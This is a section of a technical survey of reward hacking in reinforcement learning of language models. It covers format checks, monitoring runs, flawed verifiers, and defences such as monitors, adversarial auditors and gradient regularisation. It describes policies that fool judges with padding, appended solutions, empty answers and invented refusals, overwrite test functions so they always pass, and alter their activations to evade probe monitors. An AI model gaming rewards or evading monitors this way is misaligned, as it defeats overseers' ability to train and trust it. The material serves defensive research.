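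| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues report matches only the Verl checker's results on the four maths datasets. Verl mainly compares strings, while the other two checkers can interpret LaTeX and average about 93% on the same datasets. A better parser therefore recovers about half of the correct maths answers that Verl rejects, but even the best of the three checkers rejects 42% of correct answers on the broader dataset.

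Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% for two models that reason at length. It was higher for weaker models, which rarely solve the complex problems whose answers the checkers misjudge. A checker tested on the starting policy may therefore reject more correct answers later in the run.

A policy can learn to add a missing box because the rule is the same for every problem, but it can't reliably learn which notation the checker will accept because it never sees the reference answer. One problem asks at how many points the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross. The reference answer is "n choose 4", and the checker rejected a model's equivalent answer, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. In GRPO, such an answer gets a negative advantage whenever another response in the group earns a reward, so training discourages a correct solution.

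When a judge compares the answers, a format check causes only the first kind of loss, which affected about 0.3% of responses in Lyu and colleagues' sample. However, their policy had learned from its own finished, correct answers, and a model without that training could lose far more responses.

### Teaching the format first

Rahman and colleagues prevented most of these losses by fine-tuning the policy on 113,000 formatted solutions, more than six times the number of problems they used for reinforcement learning. A team without such a dataset has to generate one, and the fine-tuning may also affect what the policy can learn later.

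Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, measured that effect on Mistral-Small-24B. They fine-tuned it for 100 or 500 steps on about 15,000 short, high-quality maths solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Both versions started well ahead of the unmodified model but reached a lower maximum accuracy, and the maximum was lower after 500 steps of fine-tuning than after 100. They also less often checked their work or went back to correct mistakes.

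This result may not apply to all format training. The solutions were short, so the model may have learned to reason briefly as well as to follow a layout. Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer solutions, or fine-tuning methods that preserve variety, might avoid the problem.

A rough comparison suggests that Rahman and colleagues lost little accuracy by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also with an exact answer check as the reward, but without preliminary fine-tuning. Their version reached 80.2% on MATH-500 and 24.0% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts. Rahman and colleagues' version reached 82.5% and 22.7%, averaged over 16 attempts. The training problems and test settings differed, so the comparison could easily hide a small loss. Measuring it would require running the same reinforcement learning with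 and without the fine-tuning.

### Strict format rewards and exploration

Enforcing the format from the first step without fine-tuning can be worse. Zeng and colleagues compared two rewards on models that had received no fine-tuning. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. The other also gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, such as an answer without a box.

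With the strict reward, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, its accuracy didn't improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the start, did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

The penalty can mislead a weak policy. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two are correct but have no box, five are wrong and have no box, and one is wrong but boxed. The table gives the advantages under three rewards.

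| Response | Correctness only | Correctness times format check | −1 for a missing box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box (2) | 1.62 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Wrong, no box (5) | −0.54 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Wrong, boxed (1) | −0.54 | 0 | 2.47 |

With the penalty, the highest-scoring response in the group is wrong, and training discourages unboxed solutions equally, whether they are correct or not. This fits Zeng and colleagues' account of Llama, whose training went into meeting the format and failed to teach it how to answer. Multiplying the reward by a format check does less harm, but the policy learns nothing from this group.

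The same explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, because a policy that already follows the format should lose few correct answers. One possible cause of the shorter reasoning is the length limit. A response that runs out of tokens before reaching its boxed answer gets −1, while a short wrong answer gets 0, which makes long reasoning risky. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The recommendation to keep answers easy to check while leaving the policy free to explore is based on runs with a rule-based reward, which a policy can't fool by appending a second problem. If the policy can fool the judge this way, dropping the format rules could do far more harm than keeping them.

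*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), published in the same month, also avoided a separate format reward. Its code extracts the text between two answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if that text matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The format is still required in practice, because without the tags there is no text to compare. This worked because the prompt already led the untrained model to format most responses correctly, and the policy soon learned to format the rest. Zeng and colleagues had to simplify the prompt for their weaker models because complex prompts often made training unstable.

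A separate format reward can also discourage useful work. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to examine long videos by taking actions over several turns. When its format reward was about as large as its accuracy reward, the model soon stopped taking actions. Answering straight away, even with a random guess, reliably earned the format reward, while every action risked a format error and a reward of zero. *FrameThinker* dropped the format reward. Instead, the program that carries out the actions ends the attempt if an action is invalid, so the model loses any chance of the accuracy reward.

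Format rewards are still in use, however. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives a format reward of 1 to responses that follow its template, and uses a judge to score responses to open-ended tasks from −5 to 5. On those tasks, one point for format is small compared with the difference between a good and a bad answer, but it matters much more on tasks with checkable answers, where the accuracy reward is binary.

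Across these experiments, a format requirement did the least harm when the policy could already meet it and when following it earned no reward on its own. A team can check the first condition before training by sampling responses from the starting policy and counting how many correct ones the rule would reject.

### Scores that depend on the answer format

Format can also distort the tests a team uses to judge the finished policy. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and conversation. They instructed the model to put the marker "####" before the answer to a GSM8K problem and a box around the answer to a MATH problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training with different rewards. The first three rewards come from scalar reward models.

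| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| SkyLlama | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| SkyQwen | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| SeedX | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| Hand-picked reward for each task | 95.3 | 53.8 |

A policy that solves 73% of high-school competition problems can surely do school arithmetic. Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that the three policies with a score of zero had put all their answers in boxes, including those to GSM8K problems. They call this format hacking, but the explanation may be simpler, because a scalar reward model that ignores the marker doesn't reward the policy for keeping the two formats apart.

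The untrained model's 32% on GSM8K also seems too low. Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model with less than a fifth as many parameters. Qwen3-8B probably solved many more problems than its score reflects, so some of the 60-point gain with GPT-5 as judge may come from learning where to put the answer.

Learning a format can look like better reasoning. Suppose a model finds the right answer to a problem in 10% of its attempts, both before and after training, but boxes half of its answers before training and all of them afterwards. A test that marks unboxed answers wrong would show its success rate doubling from 5% to 10%.

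To separate gains due to format from other gains, researchers can run a control with the same starting model and problems but a reward that depends only on format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, giving a reward of 1 whenever the checker could read a final answer, right or wrong. The model's test scores improved considerably, whether it trained on about 1,200 problems or on a single one, but rewarding correctness improved them more. Only that additional improvement is evidence of something beyond format.

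Even that difference can mislead, because a policy rewarded only for format may learn to guess, as in *FrameThinker*, and its scores would then understate how much format alone can contribute. A useful second check is to regrade the same saved responses with a more tolerant extractor or a trusted judge. Any part of the gain that disappears came from the answer's format.

Whether an answer is marked correct can depend on how the extractor works. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which studies how much of the improvement on unfamiliar subjects comes from answer format, describes an extra step in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct option is a letter from A to E and the usual extraction doesn't return such a letter, the code looks for one in the text. A model that names the right option in an unexpected place could pass with this step and fail without it.

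Giving the model many attempts can also help show whether a gain comes only from format. In the example above, the chance of at least one correct, boxed answer in 128 attempts is already 99.9% before training, so a gain that comes only from format nearly vanishes. Zeng and colleagues found that the gain for Mistral-Small-24B stayed between 13 and 30 percentage points on two maths competitions with up to 128 attempts. But this test fails if the starting model rarely uses the format. A model that boxed only 1% of its answers would have a 12% chance of success in 128 attempts, and format alone could still produce a large gain.

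This problem is fairly unlikely to affect Rahman and colleagues' results because their starting policy had already learned the format. After training with the judge that gives reasons, the policy solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, up from 8. Their control with random rewards rules out extra training alone as the cause of the gain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the format check. That would have required a run that rewarded every correctly formatted response.

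Some gains are hard to attribute to either format or reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forced an untrained model to begin its response with "Alright" and recovered 35% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The word has no mathematical content, but it may lead the model to reason more carefully. When the untrained model used the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where their most likely tokens differed, it recovered 90.5% of the improvement. A small change in wording can therefore really improve the answers, and a format-only control would not necessarily reveal it.

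## Watching a run and deciding when to stop it

Format checks and audits both miss some exploits, so a team also has to watch the run. The most useful number to track is how often the judge accepts a response that a trusted check marks as wrong.

### A monitoring procedure

The test settings that Lyu and colleagues used are a reasonable starting point, and they added only about 8% to the number of responses. A team could do the following:

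1. Before training, set aside about 100 problems and choose a trusted check. Use at least 1,000 responses from the starting policy to estimate how often the judge accepts wrong ones.
2. Every 10 steps, save the policy and have it answer each problem twice. Run the judge and the trusted check on all 200 responses, and record the share that the judge accepts but the check marks as wrong.
3. From the training responses, log the average length, the number of steps and boxed results, the share with headings or bullet points, the KL divergence from the starting model, and the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward.
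4. Stop the run if the share of wrong but accepted responses is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two evaluations in a row.
5. If one of the logged numbers jumps but that share doesn't, read some recent high-reward responses before continuing.
6. After a stop, identify the exploit, fix the judge or the format rules, and restart from the last policy saved before the rise.

The trusted check has to stay out of the reward, or the policy can learn to exploit it too.

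For maths, the check can be code that compares final answers. For short factual answers, a team can count how many accepted responses contain the reference answer, as Su did. When no exact answer exists, the team can use a panel of strong models from different families, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Someone should still read a sample, because Liu and colleagues found invented refusals that fooled two strong judges.

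The team should write down the stopping rule before training, since a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. Requiring two bad results in a row prevents most false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of responses throughout a healthy run. In a sample of 200, the share will reach 15% by chance about once in 60 evaluations. Over 30 evaluations, a rule based on a single bad result would stop about 40% of healthy runs, while requiring two in a row would stop fewer than 1%. (This assumes an accurate starting value, which is why the first step uses more responses.)

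The exact threshold matters less. Lyu and colleagues applied the rule in step 4 to each pattern separately and found nine exploits in the 24 runs with their first four judges. Raising the threshold to 10 points gave the same nine. Lowering it to 2.5 points at a single evaluation gave 12, but the three additions were small rises of 5 to 13 responses out of 200.

A small sample can be enough to detect known exploits. When Lyu and colleagues applied their rule to only 28 of the 200 responses, few enough for a person to grade by hand, it still found 13 of 14 exploits, within 10 steps of when the rest of the sample revealed them. But most of the patterns they counted were rare at the start. The rule in step 4 covers all wrong responses that the judge accepts, so it can catch unknown exploits, but it also counts the judge's ordinary mistakes and needs a larger sample.

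Monitoring has to continue for the whole run, because some exploits, like the one in Rahman and colleagues' verdict-only run, appear late.

### Signs of each exploit

The logged numbers can show which exploit is spreading. Most of the signs in this table appeared in the runs already described.

| Exploit | Sign in the log | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answers | Length falls below 30 tokens and KL divergence surges | Count responses without an answer |
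| Solution appending | Length rises and the judge's reward approaches its maximum | Count boxed results and look for text after the answer |
| Persuasive layout | More headings, bullet points and stock sections | Count accepted responses that contain the reference answer |
| Padding | Length and reward rise, but the trusted score doesn't | Remove the padding and grade the responses again |
| Self-praise or invented refusals | More comments on the response's own quality; more prompts on which every response gets full marks | Remove the comments and grade again; read the refusals |
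| Step inflation | The number of steps rises with the reward | Join neighbouring steps and grade again |
| Step merging | The number of steps falls to one | Compare the number of marks with the number of step tags |
| Padded citations | More cited reasons, but no more words | Measure what share of the cited reasons is relevant |

None of these signs is proof of exploitation. Successful training also increases the KL divergence, and a policy may write longer solutions because it has learned to check its work. A sudden change without a gain in the trusted score is more suspicious, as in the collapse that Zhao and colleagues observed.

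A run that speeds up can also be a sign of an exploit. Lyu and colleagues' main runs lasted 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the responses, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise.

### Seven flawed checkers and an exact reward

Monitoring response length would not have revealed the padded citations in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a study in which a program could calculate the true reward of every response exactly. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain security decisions. A set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role, the destination of the data and earlier violations.

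The features can take only 124,416 combinations of values, so the program can try them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal sufficient reason. This is a set of features that determines the decision whatever values the other features take, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set.

Code then identifies which features the policy's explanation cites. The true reward is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason's features that the explanation cites. Explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision lose points.

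The researchers built seven kinds of flawed checker and trained the policy for 150 steps against each. They also graded every response with the exact reward, but used it for training only in control runs. The table shows the true reward at the end of training, measured on 96 cases from rule sets the policy had not trained on. The true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two values, they come from two separate runs.

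| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | Scores on average | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0 | Correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
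| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart | 0.036 | Slightly too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

The runs ended in four ways.

In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the reported reward ended at 0.940 on the test cases, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to hack the reward by citing irrelevant features. One explanation from late in the run cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55, but the checker gave it 1.00 because a set containing nearly every feature is usually enough to determine the decision.

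The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, while the explanations became 8 to 10 words shorter. The recall-only checker led to the same exploit.

With the outcome-only checker, nearly every response soon stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Logging the groups whose responses all got the same reward would have shown this almost immediately.

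A noisy checker can dilute learning. If it has a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, it misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations. At that error rate, the true reward ended below its starting value, although still above what the checker reported. At 5%, the policy improved to 0.821.

The last three checkers trained policies about as good as those trained with the exact reward, apart from one slightly weaker run with coarse categories. The LLM judge was tested in only one run, where a Claude Haiku model just listed the features that an explanation cited and code calculated the score. That result is weak evidence about judges that assess whole responses themselves.

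### Selection error

The study explains these outcomes mainly by selection error. Take two responses, a and b, where a has the lower true reward r. The selection error is how often the checker V prefers the worse one, with ties counting as half:

$$s = P\big(V(a) > V(b)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(V(a) = V(b)\big)$$

A perfect ranking gives 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. The outcome-only checker comes close to 0.5 because it gives the same score to good and bad explanations of the same decision.

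Selection error matters because GRPO uses only the differences between rewards, so scoring every response 0.3 too low does not affect training. The checker with outdated rules ended up giving rewards more than 0.3 below the true ones, and the policies trained with it still learned well.

The direction of the error matters too. A checker that scores responses too high on average can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, whereas one that scores them too low mostly wastes good responses. The researchers fitted the loss in true reward, relative to training with the exact reward, as

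$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where u is the share of training steps that produce an update. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the recall-only checker, s is 0.193 and u is 0.5, so the predicted damage is 0.175, close to the actual 0.179. For the outcome-only checker, the formula predicts only 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

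The researchers calculated these selection errors after the first set of runs, so the close fit is partly hindsight. They then repeated the experiment with different software and eight more configurations, including a second model. The sufficiency checker lowered the true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Again, checkers that score too high did more damage for a given selection error.

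The size of the reward loss did not replicate. The sufficiency checker reduced reward by 0.218 on average in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable weights, numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for the difference. The fitted constants also fell, to 0.565 and 0.175. A team can use selection error to compare checkers, but not to predict the size of the reward loss.

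Training on real security policies was also inconclusive. That task was so easy that even the run with the exact reward skipped 85 of its 150 updates, and none of the flawed checkers did measurable damage.

Of the six models tested on real, unseen policies, the one trained on the artificial rules with the sufficiency checker had the highest F1 score, 0.779, because citing nearly everything lowered its score only slightly there. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. Teams should therefore log precision and recall separately, since an average of the two can hide unnecessary citations even when the check is exact.

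To estimate its own judge's selection error, a team needs pairs of responses whose correct order it knows. The study used faithful, partial and padded explanations, explanations that cited only irrelevant features, decisions without explanations, and wrong decisions.

### Recalibrating the judge during training

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a model by the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes a training run for which testing beforehand was not enough. The model has 456 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs. Rules graded the maths and coding tasks, but judge models graded 25,000 general tasks, such as creative writing and science questions whose answers can be phrased in many ways.

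MiniMax's generative reward models favored longer responses even when a shorter one might have been better. MiniMax tried to prevent this before RL training by training the reward models on responses of many lengths and levels of quality, adding examples designed to expose their weaknesses, and refining their architecture. The bias often appeared during RL training anyway.

The team tracked whether responses were getting longer without solving more tasks or reasoning in more depth. When the policy seemed to be exploiting the judge's preference for length, they recalibrated the judge immediately. They also shaped, clipped and normalised the rewards, so that extreme scores for superficial features had less effect.

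There is little evidence for this solution. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't explain what recalibration involved or report how many times it was done. It also gives no thresholds and no comparison with a run without recalibration.

A team that uses this approach should keep its trusted check unchanged throughout, because rewards from before and after a recalibration come from different judges. A drop in reward may mean only that the new judge is stricter.

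MiniMax also stopped individual responses automatically when 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, because the model was almost certainly repeating itself. The rule was meant to keep training stable, but it would also cut off very repetitive padding.

### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

If a monitor can flag suspicious responses during training, a team can lower the reward of each flagged response or exclude it from the update instead of stopping the run.

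The two methods differ most when the monitor misses some exploits. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one correct answer, three exploits and four wrong answers. The judge gives the correct answer and the exploits a reward of 1 and the wrong answers 0, and the monitor flags two of the three exploits. If the algorithm calculates advantages only from the responses that remain, the results are as follows.

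| Treatment of flagged responses | Correct answer or missed exploit | Each flagged exploit | Each wrong answer | Total for the three exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 2.81 |
| Drop | 1.29 | No update | −0.65 | 1.29 |
| Reward of 0 | 1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward of −1 | 1.32 | −1.32 | 0 | −1.32 |

If flagged exploits are dropped from training, the exploit that the monitor missed still has a large advantage, and nothing offsets it. Only giving the flagged exploits a reward of −1 discourages the exploit overall. However, this penalty does more harm than dropping when the monitor flags a correct answer by mistake, because it trains the policy away from that answer instead of just wasting the sample.

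*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two methods on coding problems, with ten runs per setting. The loophole was in the coding tests, not in a judge. The environment graded solutions by calling a function named run_tests, and the policy could write its own version that always passed. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

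The experiments used two kinds of monitor, a language model that read the response and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. With a basic penalty from either monitor, the policy still exploited the loophole in most runs. Under penalties from the probe, the policy learned to change its activations to avoid detection. It did not learn this when flagged responses were dropped instead, but in some runs it still exploited the loophole in ways the probe had missed from the start. With the language model as monitor, dropping responses had no advantage over penalizing them.

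Small, infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking at all. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed it better, but they could also ruin the policy. When the penalty had double weight and grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving almost no correct answers.

The rewards in this experiment help explain why a penalty can fail. A solution earned 0.5 for running and 3 for passing, and the standard penalty was 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average:

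$$0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

Honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time earn about 1.25 on average, after allowing for false alarms. But if the policy solves fewer than 20% of the problems, hacking earns more than honest attempts, even though the monitor catches nine hacks out of ten. A team can do this calculation for its hardest prompts before choosing a penalty.

Wong and colleagues recommend dropping flagged responses when the monitor is a probe, and setting monitors to flag more responses even if this causes more false alarms. Their results in two other tasks were mixed. In medical conversations, where the reward imitated a judge that favours agreeing with the patient, a probe with these changes and easier prompts reduced hacking to the level of a run without the loophole. In biography writing, dropping flagged responses made the probe slightly less effective than penalising them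 did.

These results may not carry over to exploits of a judge. Code can verify whether a policy has replaced a test function, but detecting persuasive layout or padding usually takes another language model, which may share the judge's weaknesses. In the coding runs, policies that learned to fool one language model also fooled three others that weren't used in their training. If a monitor's flags affect the reward or the update, the team therefore needs a separate trusted check to decide when to stop.

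## Retraining the judge or changing the optimiser

Format rules and monitoring do not fix the judge's weaknesses. A team can also retrain the judge to reject known exploits, or change the training algorithm so that the policy is less likely to settle on them.

### Teaching a judge to reject empty answers

After their own run collapsed, Zhao and colleagues built a judge called Master-RM. They started with the 160,000 graded answers used to train Multi-sub RM, the judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, and added 20,000 responses with no content. GPT-4o-mini solved 20,000 of the questions step by step, and they kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. In one example, the sentence is only a statement that the solution will find the mode, median and average of some donations. None of these sentences matched any of the ten strings in their test.

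The table shows percentage false-positive rates on those strings across the five benchmarks, along with agreement with human graders.

| Judge | Training | Average | Highest single rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None as a judge | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
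| Master-RM-32B | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 |

The formula for Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of responses on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both accept half of all responses, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.90 means that they agree on 95%. The human grades here are majority votes by five of the researchers on 500 responses, so a difference of 0.01 amounts to two or three responses. The extra examples therefore did no visible harm to ordinary grading.

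Much of Master-RM's improvement came from ordinary graded answers, which had already brought the average down to 1.1% before the 20,000 sentences were added. On the three maths benchmarks, Multi-sub RM was already at 0.1% or below. The added sentences helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. But ordinary examples don't always help. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on genuine attempts, it became easier to fool.

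Zhao and colleagues report no training run with Master-RM as the judge, so their paper doesn't show whether a policy would find another way to exploit it. AdvJudge-Zero later found strings outside any hand-picked set that fool judges. The 20,000 sentences also contain no appended problems, persuasive layout or self-praise.

### Training one model to find exploits and another to catch them

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, don't rely on a list of known exploits. They freeze the reward model and train two other models against each other. The first, the Hacker, starts as a copy of the policy and earns

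$$R + \lambda \log A$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. R is the reward model's score, and A is the second model's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The Hacker therefore does best with responses that score highly and escape detection.

The second model, the Auditor, is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input. It is trained on responses that people preferred and on Hacker responses that are likely exploits. A Hacker response counts as a likely exploit if it scores higher than the preferred response and its activations differ from the rejected response's in a direction unlike the one that normally separates good responses from bad ones.

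In the actual training run, the Auditor no longer changes, and its estimate scales the reward:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

Among high-scoring responses, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine ones and 0.89 for exploits, so the reward alone could hardly separate them. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with the average genuine estimate keeps 79% of its reward, and one with the average exploit estimate keeps 4%.

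The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three separate tasks. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible coding tests. All figures except helpfulness and length are percentages.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
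| No defence | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The fourth row is relevant to Master-RM because it shows the effect of retraining a reward model on exploits. Retraining helped a good deal, but the new policy still gamed the tests 32% of the time. The Auditor did better with the same Hacker, with almost no loss of helpfulness. However, an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit can miss another. When transferred between coding and the other two tasks, it scored only 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5.

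These reward models are scalar, so the method may not transfer directly to judges that write a verdict. If a judge returns only 1 or 0, no response can outscore a preferred response that the judge has accepted, so the filter would discard the exploits needed to train the Auditor. A team would need another way to label exploits, such as a trusted check. It would also need access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

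### Penalising sharp gains in reward

The usual defence within the training algorithm is a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. It keeps the policy's responses close to the kind the judge scored accurately, but it discourages useful changes as well as exploits.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, penalise something else. If J is the average reward, training maximises

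$$J - \gamma \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇J measures how quickly the reward changes as the policy's weights change. Penalising the gradient's size steers the policy towards flat optima, where the reward is high and small changes to the weights hardly affect it.

The argument for why this should help starts from pairs of similar responses. Suppose a judge gives a wrong solution 1 out of 5, and gives the same solution with a few stray brackets 5 out of 5. The brackets can't have improved the mathematics that much, so at least one score is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues show that a policy at a sharp optimum is more likely to produce such pairs, and that the pairs force a minimum amount of error on the reward model:

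$$\text{excess error} \geq 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

P is the chance that two sampled responses are within distance δ of each other but differ in reward by more than K. L limits how fast the true reward can change with distance, and σ turns a difference in reward into the probability that one response is better. The error is the reward model's extra loss when it predicts which of two responses is better.

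The experiments are better evidence than the proof, which gives only a lower bound. Removing the sharp pairs therefore removes one source of error and leaves any others. The proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model generates discrete tokens. In maths, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the true reward does jump between similar responses.

In the most relevant experiments, two small Qwen2.5 policies trained on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge received the reference answer and the policy's reasoning, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table gives the policies' true accuracy in per cent and includes runs that used an exact check instead of the judge, for comparison.

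| Reward | Defence | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | n/a | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge | None | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge | KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge | Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Exact check | None | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Exact check | KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Exact check | Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a defence, the policies learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and new HTML tags, and the larger one ended up far worse than it started. Both defences prevented that collapse. But when the reward was exact, the smaller policy scored about 8 points lower with the KL penalty than without it.

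The comparison probably overstates the advantage of gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these runs, and they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation but not for the KL penalty. When they tuned both penalties, in experiments with scalar reward models on general instructions, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points for two policy sizes and by 6.4 points for a third. The results for the 1.5B policy on GSM8K also come from single runs.

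The format reward was worth up to 3 points and the judge's score at most 2, so a perfectly formatted wrong answer could outscore a correct one in the wrong format. Multiplying the judge's score by a strict format check might have blocked the stray tags more easily, but the paper doesn't test this.

To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference between the two gradients. On MATH this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%. With the penalty, the small policy did as well under the 1.5B judge as it did under a 4B judge without the penalty.

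Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour an optimum that is flat but wrong, though they haven't seen a case. The collapse onto "Thought Process:" may be an example. Once nearly every response is the same and the judge accepts about 90% of them, rewards within a group barely differ and the gradient is small, so the penalty would have to act before the policy collapsed. A team can log the size of the gradient, which rose when hacking began on GSM8K, but a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean that training is going well.

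### Training the judge alongside the policy

MiniMax recalibrated its judge whenever the policy seemed to be exploiting it. Other teams update the judge throughout the run. *Cooper* (2025) reports that this counters the reward hacking common with fixed reward models and gives better results than rules or a reward model alone. However, the method still depends on an outside language model to update the judge.

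*RL Tango* trains the judge by reinforcement learning too. The judge receives a reward of 1 when its final verdict matches the known correctness of the solution, plus up to 0.8 for following its own output format, and it takes one training step for every three by the policy. Most early solutions were wrong, so at first the judge learned to answer "incorrect" every time. *RL Tango* fixed this by weighting each example by one over the square root of its class's frequency. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, each correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one.

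The trained judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. *RL Tango* also argues that sampling the judge's verdicts makes them harder to hack, but doesn't measure this. Sampling alone is a weak defence, since an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time still gets an average reward of 0.6.

*$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to grade the solutions. This creates a new exploit, because the model can write obviously wrong solutions and earn reward for grading them as wrong. To prevent this, the method trains grading only on pairs with at least one correct solution. The model also earns grading rewards only for scores near 0 or 1, which stops it from hedging.

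The methods in *RL Tango* and *$V_1$* both require a way to tell which solutions are correct. When code can check this, it can supply the policy's main reward, as it does in *RL Tango*, and the judge only adds more detailed feedback. If a judge is the only grader, these methods have no trusted signal to correct it with.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can exploit

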